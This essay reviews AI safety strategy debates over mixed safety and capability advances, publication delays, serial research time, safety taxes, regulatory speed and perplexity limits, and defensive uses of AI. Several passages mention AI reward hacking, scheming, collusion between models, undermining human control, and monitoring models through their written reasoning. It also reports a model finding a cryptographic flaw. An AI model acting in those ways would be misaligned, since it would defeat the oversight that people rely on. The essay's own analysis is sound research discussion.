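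For example, suppose the useful period begins when AI reaches level 8 on some scale and ends at level 10. If heavy investment starts now and AI gains one level a year, the period runs from year 8 to year 10. If investment starts three years later, but cheaper chips raise the pace to 1.25 levels a year, the period runs from year 9.4 to year 11. The delay postpones level 10 by a year but shortens the useful period by nearly five months.

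However, an early success can attract money that speeds up later progress. If AI in the early-investment case gains two levels a year after reaching level 8, the useful period lasts only one year and ends in year 9. Starting early then leaves less time overall and less time when AI is close to the dangerous level.

Ngo thinks the real outcome is closer to this second case. AI investment has grown so much that the capital spending of five technology companies exceeds global investment in oil and gas production. He also thinks people tend to defend speeding up one input, such as algorithms, by assuming that another, such as the supply of chips, will limit progress later. If safety researchers justify speeding up every input this way, no input will be left to limit progress.

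Ngo adds that many safety researchers now take seriously the possibility that AI could rapidly improve its own software without more chips, in which case a chip shortage would do little to slow it. One reply was that even this progress would be slower if fewer chips existed when it began. That is a fair point, but it doesn't help if ChatGPT also led companies to buy chips sooner. The overhang arguments are the weakest part of Christiano's defence. Marks, who finds most of the defence solid, writes that they "seem bad or half-baked in retrospect".

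### Ngo's argument against judging research by its marginal impact

Ngo argues that the distinction between alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning, and that people can no longer rely on it to justify their work. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

Ngo's main evidence is that researchers with safety motives at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all helped to build larger language models and then added preference training. DeepMind presented its chatbot Sparrow as an improvement in alignment, and Demis Hassabis, who leads the company, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic's first paper described a general-purpose assistant as a laboratory for alignment. In Ngo's reading, its researchers were creating an assistant in order to have something to align,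 rather than correcting one that already existed.

This history complicates the argument that someone else would have done the work. Suppose three laboratories each believe that holding back would delay chatbots by only a month, because the other two are close behind. Each may be right, but if all three have safety motives and hold back, the delay might be two years. A laboratory that considers only its own choice will miss this, so Ngo advises researchers to decide as if they were choosing for a much wider group of people.

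Ngo also thinks that arguments about marginal impact, meaning the difference made by one more person or project, make it easy for people to deceive themselves. People can imagine many ways the future might have gone without their work, and a researcher with a salary, a reputation or a strong wish to be useful can choose one that makes the work look good. The justifications can also become very indirect. One person works on the hardest alignment problems, another builds tools for that person, and a third trains larger models so that the tools have something to work on. Each step sounds reasonable, but the third person's work may advance capability far more than alignment. Ngo compares this reasoning to that of an investor who buys into a bubble and plans to sell just before it bursts.

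As a remedy, he proposes that researchers say publicly which beliefs a decision depends on, and admit when one of those beliefs turns out to be wrong. He also favours research aimed at deep scientific understanding over work whose value depends on a complicated forecast. In *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, he extends the criticism to building automated alignment researchers.

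### Replies to Ngo

Marks accepts many of Ngo's examples but thinks safety research can't be judged by acceleration alone. Many of the most visible faults of AI products are alignment faults, so almost any progress on alignment will make them easier to sell. He wants the benefits counted too. Current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, their written reasoning lets people monitor them, and they can help with tasks that are hard to grade. Marks gives some of the credit to past safety work and to the choice of language models as the route to general AI. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected but attributes most of this to luck.

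Marks compares some safety researchers to engineers who improve weapons targeting in the hope of sparing civilians, knowing that they will also make their army more effective. Ngo likes the comparison. Whether the engineers do more good than harm depends on how many civilians they save and how much longer or more widely the army fights as a result, neither of which can be determined from their intentions.

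Another critic told Ngo that he couldn't call the reasoning discredited without estimating how much harm it had done. Ngo conceded that he couldn't show that a careful accounting would find net harm, because it would depend on the same unreliable counterfactuals. He also learned that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a leading pessimist about AI, had praised the summarisation paper because its researchers had anticipated that the method would break down under too much optimisation and had measured how much. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards seeing the early work as a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

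In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, from September 2026, Christiano warns that reinforcement learning could lead AI agents to undermine human control in pursuit of reward. He puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. The statement doesn't address Ngo's argument about preference training.

*Safetywashing* proposes replacing verbal arguments with measurements of how closely scores on safety tests correlate with general capability. These measurements count against Ngo's broadest claim, since they do distinguish some safety properties from general capability. But they don't resolve his objection to forecasts, because a correlation between test scores doesn't show what other people will build. Ngo's argument is strongest against using the label "alignment research" to excuse a project from further questions.

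### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, such as which parts do a particular job. Studying a finished model doesn't change it, so this work can speed up capability only later, if developers use the findings to build more capable models.

In 2022, for example, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it before will follow it again. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Okafor", an induction head helps the model to predict "Okafor" after the next "Mrs". Later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues were looking for an alternative to the transformer, the standard design for language models, that would process long texts with less computation. They used a test based on induction heads and a related memory test to find out what earlier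 alternatives lacked. They then designed a new component, H3, that did well on both tests, and later researchers built on it.

Designers of general-purpose models used the finding, so it did contribute to capability. But they also had the other memory test, and might well have found the same weakness without the work on induction heads. The finding didn't attract large investments either. It therefore probably sped up capability much less than preference training, which fixed a problem that every customer could see.

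Interpretability could speed up capability more if it became good at finding faults that companies can profitably fix. Marks favours practical applications because they show which findings are real, and he thinks the field has produced a lot of illusory progress. Ngo prefers curiosity-driven work, including Anthropic's early studies of how parts of a model work together. A finding that improves a product is more likely to be true, but it is also more likely to speed up AI. Research without applications may do little harm only because its findings are wrong.

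### Publishing, delaying or withholding a result

Researchers who expect a result to speed up AI can still choose when to publish it and how much to reveal. Marks asks whether it would be good for all AI developers to know about his work. If so, publishing spreads the benefit and lets outsiders find mistakes. He has been publishing less lately, partly because some of his work involves Anthropic's private training methods and some makes models more valuable commercially. If a company uses a result but keeps it secret, its models still become more capable, and other developers can't use the result to make theirs safer.

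Delaying publication reduces the acceleration only until someone else finds the result. In the earlier example, where the team had a one-year lead and brought AI forward by a week, waiting six months to publish would halve the acceleration. It would also halve how long outsiders benefited early, unless the team privately shared the safety-relevant part with people who could use it.

Developers have delayed both papers and products. According to one of Ngo's commenters, researchers at OpenAI waited about six months before publishing their paper on scaling laws, which describe how predictably language models improve with more data, parameters and computation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company had a usable version of Claude before ChatGPT came out and held it back for fear of accelerating a race. The delay did not stop OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT. Another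 commenter thinks that an earlier release might have given Anthropic the prominence and political influence that OpenAI has now. For anyone who trusts Anthropic more than OpenAI, missing that chance would be a drawback of the delay.

MIRI went further in 2018 and made most of its research nondisclosed by default, so staff kept new results inside the institute unless they saw a particular reason to release them. MIRI expected this to make it harder to get outside criticism, assess possible recruits and persuade donors to support the work. In 2020 it announced that its main new line of research had largely failed. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, but it prevented outsiders from correcting the ideas or learning which approaches to avoid.

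Withholding an idea can also delay a benefit that nobody has foreseen. Ngo reports that Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, knew how to prompt a model to produce a chain of thought more than a year before the technique became widespread, and didn't publicise it for fear of speeding up AI. Another researcher, who had urged the open-source group EleutherAI to keep quiet about it, is no longer sure this made any difference. Chain-of-thought reasoning made models more capable but also easier to monitor.

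Researchers who hold back work that could advance capability also put themselves at a disadvantage. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, replied to Ngo that researchers get almost no credit for steps they don't take. In early 2023 his group discussed why language models were poor at long tasks and how to improve them, for example by giving them space to make notes. The members saw these ideas would advance capability, so they didn't write about them and worked on other things. Kulveit thinks publishing would probably have made the group larger and better known. Instead, it had trouble keeping staff and raising money until its funding improved in 2026. He doubts that most people can keep making such sacrifices without gradually persuading themselves that the more rewarding work is harmless.

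Ngo answered that a community that does give credit for restraint will achieve more in the long run, even if it stays small. But credit requires evidence, and anyone can claim to have had a dangerous idea and kept quiet. One commenter proposed publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text of an idea. Once the idea became public, its author could reveal the text and others could check that it matched the code. Another replied that proving an idea was good would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments, and few people would do that for work they meant to abandon. A third suggested counting harmful work against the people who do it. Funders could do this more easily than reward restraint, which, unlike published work, usually leaves no record.

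## Deciding whether a mixed advance is worth making

Many safety methods also make AI somewhat more capable. The simplest test of such a project is whether it advances safety more than capability, which is the idea behind the safety-capabilities balance. Some researchers defend their work by saying it produces two units of alignment progress for each unit of capability progress.

A funder can compare an advance's effects on safety and capability by converting both into research time. Suppose alignment researchers complete 50 person-years of work every year. A new method saves them 200 person-years but also brings dangerous AI two years closer. They lose the 100 person-years they would have completed in those two years, so the method leaves them 100 ahead. If it brought dangerous AI five years closer, they would lose 250 person-years and end up 50 behind.

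### Work that more people can't speed up

Nate Soares, of MIRI, argued in 2022 that this kind of arithmetic is wrong because it treats all person-years as interchangeable. In his deliberately simple model, aligning human-level AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people working in parallel could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chunks of 25 years. Different people can work on the four chunks in parallel, but each chunk takes at least 25 years because every step in it depends on the one before.

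Suppose human-level AI is 27 years away, and a project completes 100 of the 900 parallel person-years but brings human-level AI three years closer. A team of 160 people could finish the remaining 800 person-years in five years, but researchers now have only 24 years for the serial chunks, which take 25. Without the project, they would have finished those chunks with two years to spare. The project would leave them a year short even if it completed all 900 parallel person-years.

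Soares thinks observing how current models behave is mostly parallel work, because many people can do it at once, while finding the right concepts is more serial. His examples are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, which he doubts anyone could have achieved without years of rethinking the basic ideas. Sometimes a new generation of researchers has to learn flawed concepts before anyone can see how to replace them. If alignment needs several such rounds, a rush of talent and money in the final five years will come too late.

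He does not object to every mixed advance. He is more favourable to theoretical research on how minds pursue goals, even though it might also advance capability, because he thinks it contributes more to the serial part. On his view, a funder should ask which kind of safety work a project advances before asking how much.

### Where the argument can fail

Soares's conclusion depends heavily on how much time is left. If human-level AI is 40 years away, researchers can lose three years and still have time for the 25 years of serial work. If it is three years away, they will not finish that work with or without the project.

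The shorter estimate is closer to what AI companies now expect. About 1,337 employees of leading companies signed a 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (reprinted by Clark in *Import AI 467*), which says the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right and the serial part takes people 25 years, turning down mixed projects will hardly help. Researchers would need either a very long slowdown or a much faster way to do the serial work.

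Nobody knows how long the serial part takes, so the cut-off is less sharp. Suppose it is equally likely to take any time between 5 and 45 years. The chance of finishing is 55% with 27 years left and 47.5% with 24, so each lost year lowers the chance by 2.5 percentage points. If the parallel part has an independent 60% chance of being ready in time, the project would have to raise that chance to about 70% to make up for three lost years.

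Few projects would bring AI anywhere near three years closer, though. Christiano and Habryka's estimates of the effect of ChatGPT as a whole ranged from 1 to 16 weeks. If each lost year lowers the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points, a project that brings AI a week closer lowers it by about 0.05 points. A modest contribution to the parallel work could outweigh that. But a hundred such projects would bring AI almost two years closer, so a funder who approves that many should judge them as a group.

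Some serial work may also have to wait for stronger models, as research on debate did. The time available for that work then runs from the first model good enough for the research to the first dangerous one. A project that brings both models three years closer doesn't change the length of this period. Soares expects the period to be short, because several teams often make the same discovery at about the same time and the field tends to publish its important ideas. If he is right, a project helps most when it brings the useful models forward by more than the dangerous ones.

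Models might also do serial work faster than people can. In the example with 24 years left, suppose models triple the speed of serial work during the last four years. Researchers then get 20 years at normal speed and the equivalent of 12 more, which is enough to finish a piece of work that needs 25 years of serial effort.

The case for this has become much stronger since 2022. AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove, as Landymore (2026) mentions in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. But people or computers can check a proof, whereas nobody has a comparable way to check whether a concept of alignment is the right one.

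Open-ended research has been harder for models. Clark describes a study in which researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. It solved the engineering problems, but the papers' authors rejected both of its reports, partly because they contained nothing new. The model had settled on a narrow approach early and had trouble changing it. Stronger models have come out since, but in September 2026 OpenAI said that high-level planning was still only a minimal share of the work its researchers handed to AI agents, according to Fortune (2026). Models may therefore speed up work on well-defined serial problems some time before they can find the concepts Soares has in mind.

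### The safety tax

Developers are less likely to use a safety method that slows them down. The safety tax is the extra cost or delay of building a system safely. Suppose a careless company needs 12 months to build a powerful system and a careful one needs 15, so the tax is three months. If the careful company started two months earlier, it will still finish a month behind. A new method that cuts the tax to one month would let it finish a month ahead. The method could be worth having even if it also made both companies two weeks faster.

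Soares's model leaves out this benefit because in it researchers either finish the alignment work in time or don't. A method can reduce the tax without advancing the serial work, by making existing precautions less burdensome.

The tax probably changes as AI becomes more capable. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, tentatively expects it to rise and then fall:

- **Systems about as capable as people:** The tax needed to avoid an existential catastrophe is low. Such a system would find it hard to build up independent power or run a secret laboratory, and companies can look for signs that it is trying.
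- **Mildly to moderately superhuman systems:** The tax is highest. Models may have automated much of capability research while safety research still depends on people.
- **Strongly superhuman systems:** The tax falls, because earlier systems have worked out much of the theory and practice of safety. People also understand the dangers better, so they find it easier to agree on precautions.

Capability research may be easier to automate because its results are easier to score. Safety research may need more judgement about questions that nobody can test yet. In a reply to Cotton-Barratt, Will Aldred put only a 30% or 40% chance on superintelligent AI having enough philosophical competence by default to avoid a catastrophe, even if it tries to do what people want. Cotton-Barratt answered that designing safe successors needs the more limited skill of reasoning well about factual questions that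 experiments cannot settle. Developers could train this skill on problems whose answers they already know.

AI is unusual because earlier versions can change the safety tax on later ones. Better AI might help people do more research and negotiate treaties, whereas better solar panels don't help with either. The tax will peak at a lower level if developers automate safety research before capability research, and at a higher level if they do the reverse. A mixed project's immediate effect on capability may therefore matter less than the kind of research it helps to automate. A tool that helps models test one another for deception would probably lower the tax, while one that speeds up every kind of experiment might help capability research more than safety research.

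### When the stakes rise faster than alignment improves

Boaz Barak sees the remaining work differently from Soares. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, he writes that he does not believe alignment is missing just one clever idea. He wants ways to use more computation to improve honesty, monitoring and obedience to instructions, and he expects this to take many rounds of experiments. Those rounds are partly serial too, since researchers have to see one result before they plan the next test, but each round may take weeks or months instead of decades.

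Barak thinks alignment is improving, but too slowly for the rising stakes. Models still have problems with dishonesty, reward hacking and deliberate attacks, and companies keep giving them more important work. He disagrees with people who hope that today's models are aligned well enough to do the remaining alignment research themselves. He writes that AI can help with the experiments but won't be a "magic bullet", and that companies will use it for riskier work in the meantime, including capability research.

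Suppose that each year failures become half as common but the harm from each one triples, so expected harm grows by 50% a year. Suppose also that a mixed advance makes failures 20% less common but causes every later model to arrive sooner.

| Time by which later models arrive sooner | Expected harm at a given date, compared with no project |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 11% lower |
| 6 months | 2% lower |
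| 12 months | 20% higher |

Even with no acceleration, a single 20% reduction would offset less than seven months of growth in harm. A method that made failures fall by two thirds each year, instead of by half, would stop expected harm from growing. Barak similarly describes his research as an attempt to make the alignment line steeper.

He also sees some good news. Alignment has kept improving even though models have passed the point where people can reliably supervise them at scale. He sees no very significant scheming or collusion among models, which means developers can use some models to monitor others. If that changed, developers might no longer be able to measure alignment, let alone improve it. The worst news, in his view, is that governments and other institutions are not preparing for AI. He calls this perhaps the best argument for a pause, but he thinks a pause is impractical and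 isn't confident that governments would use the time well.

### When slowing capability reduces risk

Differential progress can also come from slowing capability. Bostrom's original principle included delaying dangerous technologies, and each month of delay gives safety researchers another month to work. But delay also leaves more time for other disasters, such as engineered pandemics, which a superintelligence that did what people wanted might prevent. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) compared how much a year of alignment research would reduce the risk from AI with how much a year without superintelligent AI would increase other risks.

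McAleese guessed that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower this by one percentage point. On these estimates, delaying superintelligent AI would reduce total risk as long as other risks grew by less than a point a year. Natural disasters add only about 0.0001 points a year, so the comparison depends mainly on dangers that people create, such as engineered viruses.

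#### A limit on monthly risk

Delay can also increase the risk from AI itself. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The danger comes partly from operating a model, which adds up month by month, and partly from each step to a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both. In symbols, the danger at any moment is

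(danger of operating the model + danger per step × speed of progress) × *e*^(−*S*),

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so it adds to the danger of operating models. It reduces total risk only if the company gains enough from the extra time, usually by learning more about safety.

Gan's main scenario takes its numbers from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It assumes that AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, and that at full speed, the chance of permanently losing control of AI during that period is 75%. Other forecasters give much lower figures, and the model's percentages are only as reliable as these inputs.

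In this scenario, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. A one-month pause at the start would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. By the same arithmetic, a mixed project that brought the whole period forward by a month would have to cut later danger by about 8% to break even. After about month 16, however, an extra month at the usual level of safety research increases the risk, because the current model is already dangerous and there is less danger ahead for new knowledge to prevent.

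Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a limit on delay. The ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and no stage of development may be delayed by more than 12 months, since a rival country might otherwise catch up. To meet the ceiling, a company must cut the danger of the final model by a factor of 57, or nearly six halvings. If it put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole reduction about 17. It has 30 months in total, so even then it can't meet the ceiling if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

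| Productivity of safety research, compared with the scenario | Can a regulator promise both limits? |
|---|---|
| Below 57% | No, whatever rule it chooses |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown |
| 69% or more | Yes, if the company does only safety research for a year and then develops AI at the original pace |

The policy in the last row works because computing power doubles every six months. After a year, the company can repeat its original development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. At 69% productivity this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers would receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years.

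Slowing down can backfire if safety research produces no useful knowledge. One rule in the model limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power, which extends the 18 months to 30. If safety research is useless, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Barak doubts whether anyone would use a pause well, and this result estimates the added risk if no one did.

The model also includes something like Soares's serial work. Giving safety research 20 times its usual share of computing power makes it only about 2.7 times as fast. However, knowledge from early AI systems fully protects later ones in the model. If half of that knowledge became obsolete and safety research became three times as productive by the end, the best time to start a year-long pause would move from the beginning to about month nine.

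Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so a regulator could not yet tell which row of the table applies. Some rules would also require regulators to decide what counts as safety research. An AI Futures Project proposal, for example, would reserve 25% of a company's computing power for published safety research. A company could try to count preference training towards that share.

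#### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator who doesn't know whether a technology will be good or bad. People can learn about it by using more of it, which may do irreversible harm, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but gives too little weight to harm or too much to gains. The regulator sets a maximum level for each date and revises it as evidence arrives.

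They prove that this adaptive speed limit guarantees the best worst-case result, whatever extra information the company has and however much its interests differ from society's in the assumed direction. The main reason is that a company with an appetite for risk will stay below the limit only if it sees a good reason for caution, and society would then have at least as much reason to want caution. They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon.

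Waiting becomes more valuable if safety researchers can use the time to make a bad technology good. Koh and Sanguanmoo report that their results still hold in that case. They don't calculate how fast AI should advance, and they leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them. They also assume that the regulator can observe how far the technology has advanced, which is difficult to do with AI.

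### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring that advance by perplexity, a measure of text prediction that also tracks unwritten reasoning (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and lower values are better. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematics problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

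He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. This would make differential progress a rule, since safety would have to improve before capabilities could advance past the limit.

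Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, supported the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which would rise as developers demonstrated adequate safeguards. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That criticism is too dismissive, because each increase would depend on safeguards, but the essay doesn't name an outside body to decide whether they are adequate.

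Perplexity has an advantage over limits on computing power alone, which would miss gains from using that power more efficiently. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, who points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such gains.

Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 91. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.91 and 0.70. A limit of 0.75 would stop only the second company. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, but the companies would also have to test their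 models on the same text.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so the figures can't be compared. A company could also stay within a limit by choosing test code that is harder for its models to predict.

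Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. According to Kaplan, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. A limit on loss would apply equally to both. It could also lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Pachocki mentions other measurements that could correct this, but companies would have to agree on what those are. Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, which would make any measure harder to manipulate.

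Landymore reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. A two-week wait would do almost nothing to help with a problem that takes 25 years to solve. In Gan's scenario, two weeks of ordinary safety research would remove about 4% of later danger, but only if the wait slowed the whole field. A company that waits alone mostly loses ground to its rivals, which is why the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort.

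A binding limit on capability would strengthen the case for mixed advances. Without one, a method that improves monitoring and adds a little capability brings the next dangerous model closer. If companies had to wait at a limit until monitoring was good enough, the added capability would not let them cross it sooner, so a funder could give more weight to the improvement in monitoring. This applies only if the limit covers the kind of capability the method adds. For example, a limit on loss alone would not cover gains from reinforcement learning.

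## Advancing protective uses of AI

Even if nobody can make a model safer without also making it more capable, people can choose which of its uses to develop first. A model that could help someone design a dangerous virus could also help companies that make custom DNA spot orders for one. For either use, someone has to collect data, build software around the model, test it and persuade people to rely on it. A funder can speed up this work for the protective use alone.

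Suppose a new model can already help both criminals and the DNA companies that screen orders. To use invented numbers, criminals will need two years to make use of it, while the companies will need four, because nobody has collected examples of suspicious orders and customers dislike delays. People are then exposed for two years. If a funder pays for the examples and a faster screening service, and the companies are ready in two years as a result, the gap closes even though the model's capabilities haven't changed.

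Advancing protective uses of AI applies Bostrom's principle to the uses of a single technology. Funders can do this without separating safety from capability inside the model, but they still have to judge which uses protect people and whether work on those uses will also help attackers.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed a programme of this kind in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He was responding to a manifesto by Marc Andreessen that called for more enthusiasm about technology and markets. Buterin shares much of the enthusiasm but doubts that the pursuit of profit will lead developers to the best technologies. He points out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and that solar power improved after decades of climate concern led governments and companies to fund research.

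He calls his alternative d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025) he favours technologies that help people defend themselves more than they help anyone do harm, and that don't require people to hand more power to a central authority. He thinks these two criteria belong together, because people who can't easily defend themselves tend to end up ruled by whoever is strongest.

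Buterin applies the criteria to four fields. Physical defence includes solar panels and batteries, which keep working when a central supply fails. Defence against disease includes air filters, wastewater testing and vaccines whose recipes anyone can use. For computers, he favours secure hardware and mathematical proofs that software is correct. For public debate, he favours tools such as Community Notes, which lets social network users add corrections to misleading posts. Most of these would be useful whether the danger came from an AI system, a criminal or a government.

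Much of this work is hard to profit from, because a project that gives away its designs may have nothing to sell. Buterin therefore wants better ways to fund public goods. In one of his schemes, jurors compare two projects at a time and judge which contributed more to a result. AI models extend their judgements to thousands of other pairs, and the scheme favours the models that agree best with the jurors. He prefers small comparisons because people are bad at large ones. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. But some defensive projects can attract ordinary investors. 80,000 Hours advertised a start-up programme for defensive technology that covers founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000.

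Buterin found one criticism from people who work on AI safety most compelling. They said his programme might suit a world with fifty years to prepare, but superintelligence could arrive in about six, so people also have to slow dangerous work down. Buterin suggests two ways to buy time. Courts could make people pay for damage done with AI, including the owners of any equipment that an AI system hijacks, which would give everyone a reason to secure their computers. If that were not enough, governments could require large AI chips to stop working unless three international bodies approved their use each week. By withholding approval, these bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. The second proposal would give them a great deal of central power, even if they had to treat everyone alike, so it is hard to reconcile with Buterin's own second criterion.

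### Forethought's proposal

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, make a narrower proposal for Forethought, a research organisation. They want to speed up AI tools that help people avoid existential catastrophes, and they describe three groups of them:

- **Tools for understanding.** AI systems could forecast new technologies, check facts or help people think through difficult moral questions.
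- **Tools for cooperation.** An AI negotiator could look for agreements that suit many countries at once. An AI inspector could check that a country is keeping to a treaty without revealing its other secrets.
- **Tools against particular dangers.** These include systems that detect new diseases early, protect AI companies' secrets from thieves or carry out safety research.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't expect to bring any of these tools forward by decades, because companies will build the profitable ones anyway. A funder might speed up an obviously profitable tool by only weeks, but could speed up one that few customers would pay for by many months or even years. When AI is improving quickly, a few months could determine whether a protective tool arrives before the danger it addresses.

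Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest four ways to gain that time. Funders can pay for specialised data and for tests of whether a tool works, since developers find it easier to improve what they can score. Programmers can build software that helps an existing model do a particular job, even if the next model will make it obsolete. Supporters can persuade companies and governments to reserve computing power for protective work. They can also deal with obstacles outside the model itself, such as a confusing interface or an agency that isn't ready to use the tool. As of early 2025, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought about 30% of the people working on existential risk should focus on advancing protective uses of AI.

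*Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) considers whether speeding up particular applications would also speed up AI in general. It expects a negotiation tool to have little effect, apart from attracting some investment and drawing some talented people away from other AI work. A tool that automates research could have a much larger effect, so the paper proposes comparing the benefit of having it sooner with the benefit of the extra time to prepare if it came later. It also favors tests on which developers can do well without making a model better at everything else, which reflects the same concern as the capabilities correlation.

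Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe their proposal as a version of defensive acceleration that covers only AI and focuses on existential risk. They don't require decentralisation, but they warn that better tools for cooperation could help a small group seize and keep power. They prioritise speeding up good uses because one team can do that without anyone's permission, while slowing down bad uses usually takes wide agreement. The proposal can help defenders catch up, but it doesn't stop others from moving faster, since a team building a harmful tool doesn't need permission either.

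### Whether markets will supply the protection

A funder who pays for a tool that companies were about to build achieves very little. Nielsen suggests asking which protective technologies today's markets and institutions already support, which they neglect, and what would have to change for them to support the neglected ones.

Nielsen finds that markets handle a danger well when it is immediate and obvious to customers. The de Havilland Comet was the first commercial jet airliner, and three of them crashed in its first year. The Comet never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Nielsen calls this feedback a safety loop. It works badly when the harm falls on other people, takes decades to appear or is hard to trace to its source. Refrigerators show both outcomes. Manufacturers replaced ammonia, which could poison a household, with CFCs, which were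 much safer in the kitchen. But CFCs damaged the ozone layer, and no customer had a reason to pay more for a refrigerator that didn't.

Banks will probably buy fraud-detection AI without a charity's help, because they lose money to fraud themselves. But a company that carefully screens DNA orders bears all the cost, while the benefit goes to everyone who might otherwise have caught a disease made with that DNA. The company may also lose customers to a competitor that doesn't screen. A grant could pay for the first screening tool, but companies would still need a reason to keep using it.

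Nielsen thinks the lasting solution is to change institutions so they favour protective technology much more strongly, while keeping the values of a liberal society. Taxes on risky activities are one possibility, and Buterin's liability rule would have a similar effect. Nielsen admits he has made little progress on how to make such changes. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's approach is quicker, since it needs only money and people, but it works best for tools that somebody will want to keep using after the grant ends.

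### The same skill in different hands

Cybersecurity is a hard test for all these proposals because a model that finds software flaws, like a fuzzer, is as useful to attackers as to the software's owners. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier compares this to medicine, where doctors can't learn to treat poisoning without learning how poisons work. He argues that few doctors become poisoners, partly because their long training also gives them a professional code. AI gives people the ability to do harm without that training.

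Schneier considers three remedies and expects all of them to fail. Companies can train models to refuse harmful requests or report the people who make them, but people can download open models and run them without such controls. Companies could try to remove the dangerous knowledge from models, but defenders need it too. The remaining option is to use AI for defence as widely as possible.

He overstates one point when he writes that open models are already as good as the best closed ones. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. A lag of that length matters to defenders who can act quickly.

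#### The attack on HAWK

A case from July 2026 shows how much the outcome can depend on timing. HAWK was a method for creating digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the signature methods in use today. It had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition, and in May NIST advanced it to the third round (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

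HAWK relied on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with very many dimensions. It disguised a simple lattice, and an attacker had to work out how the disguised lattice matched the original. Mathematicians had proved that finding a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make this easier, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found one. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped the model organise its work.

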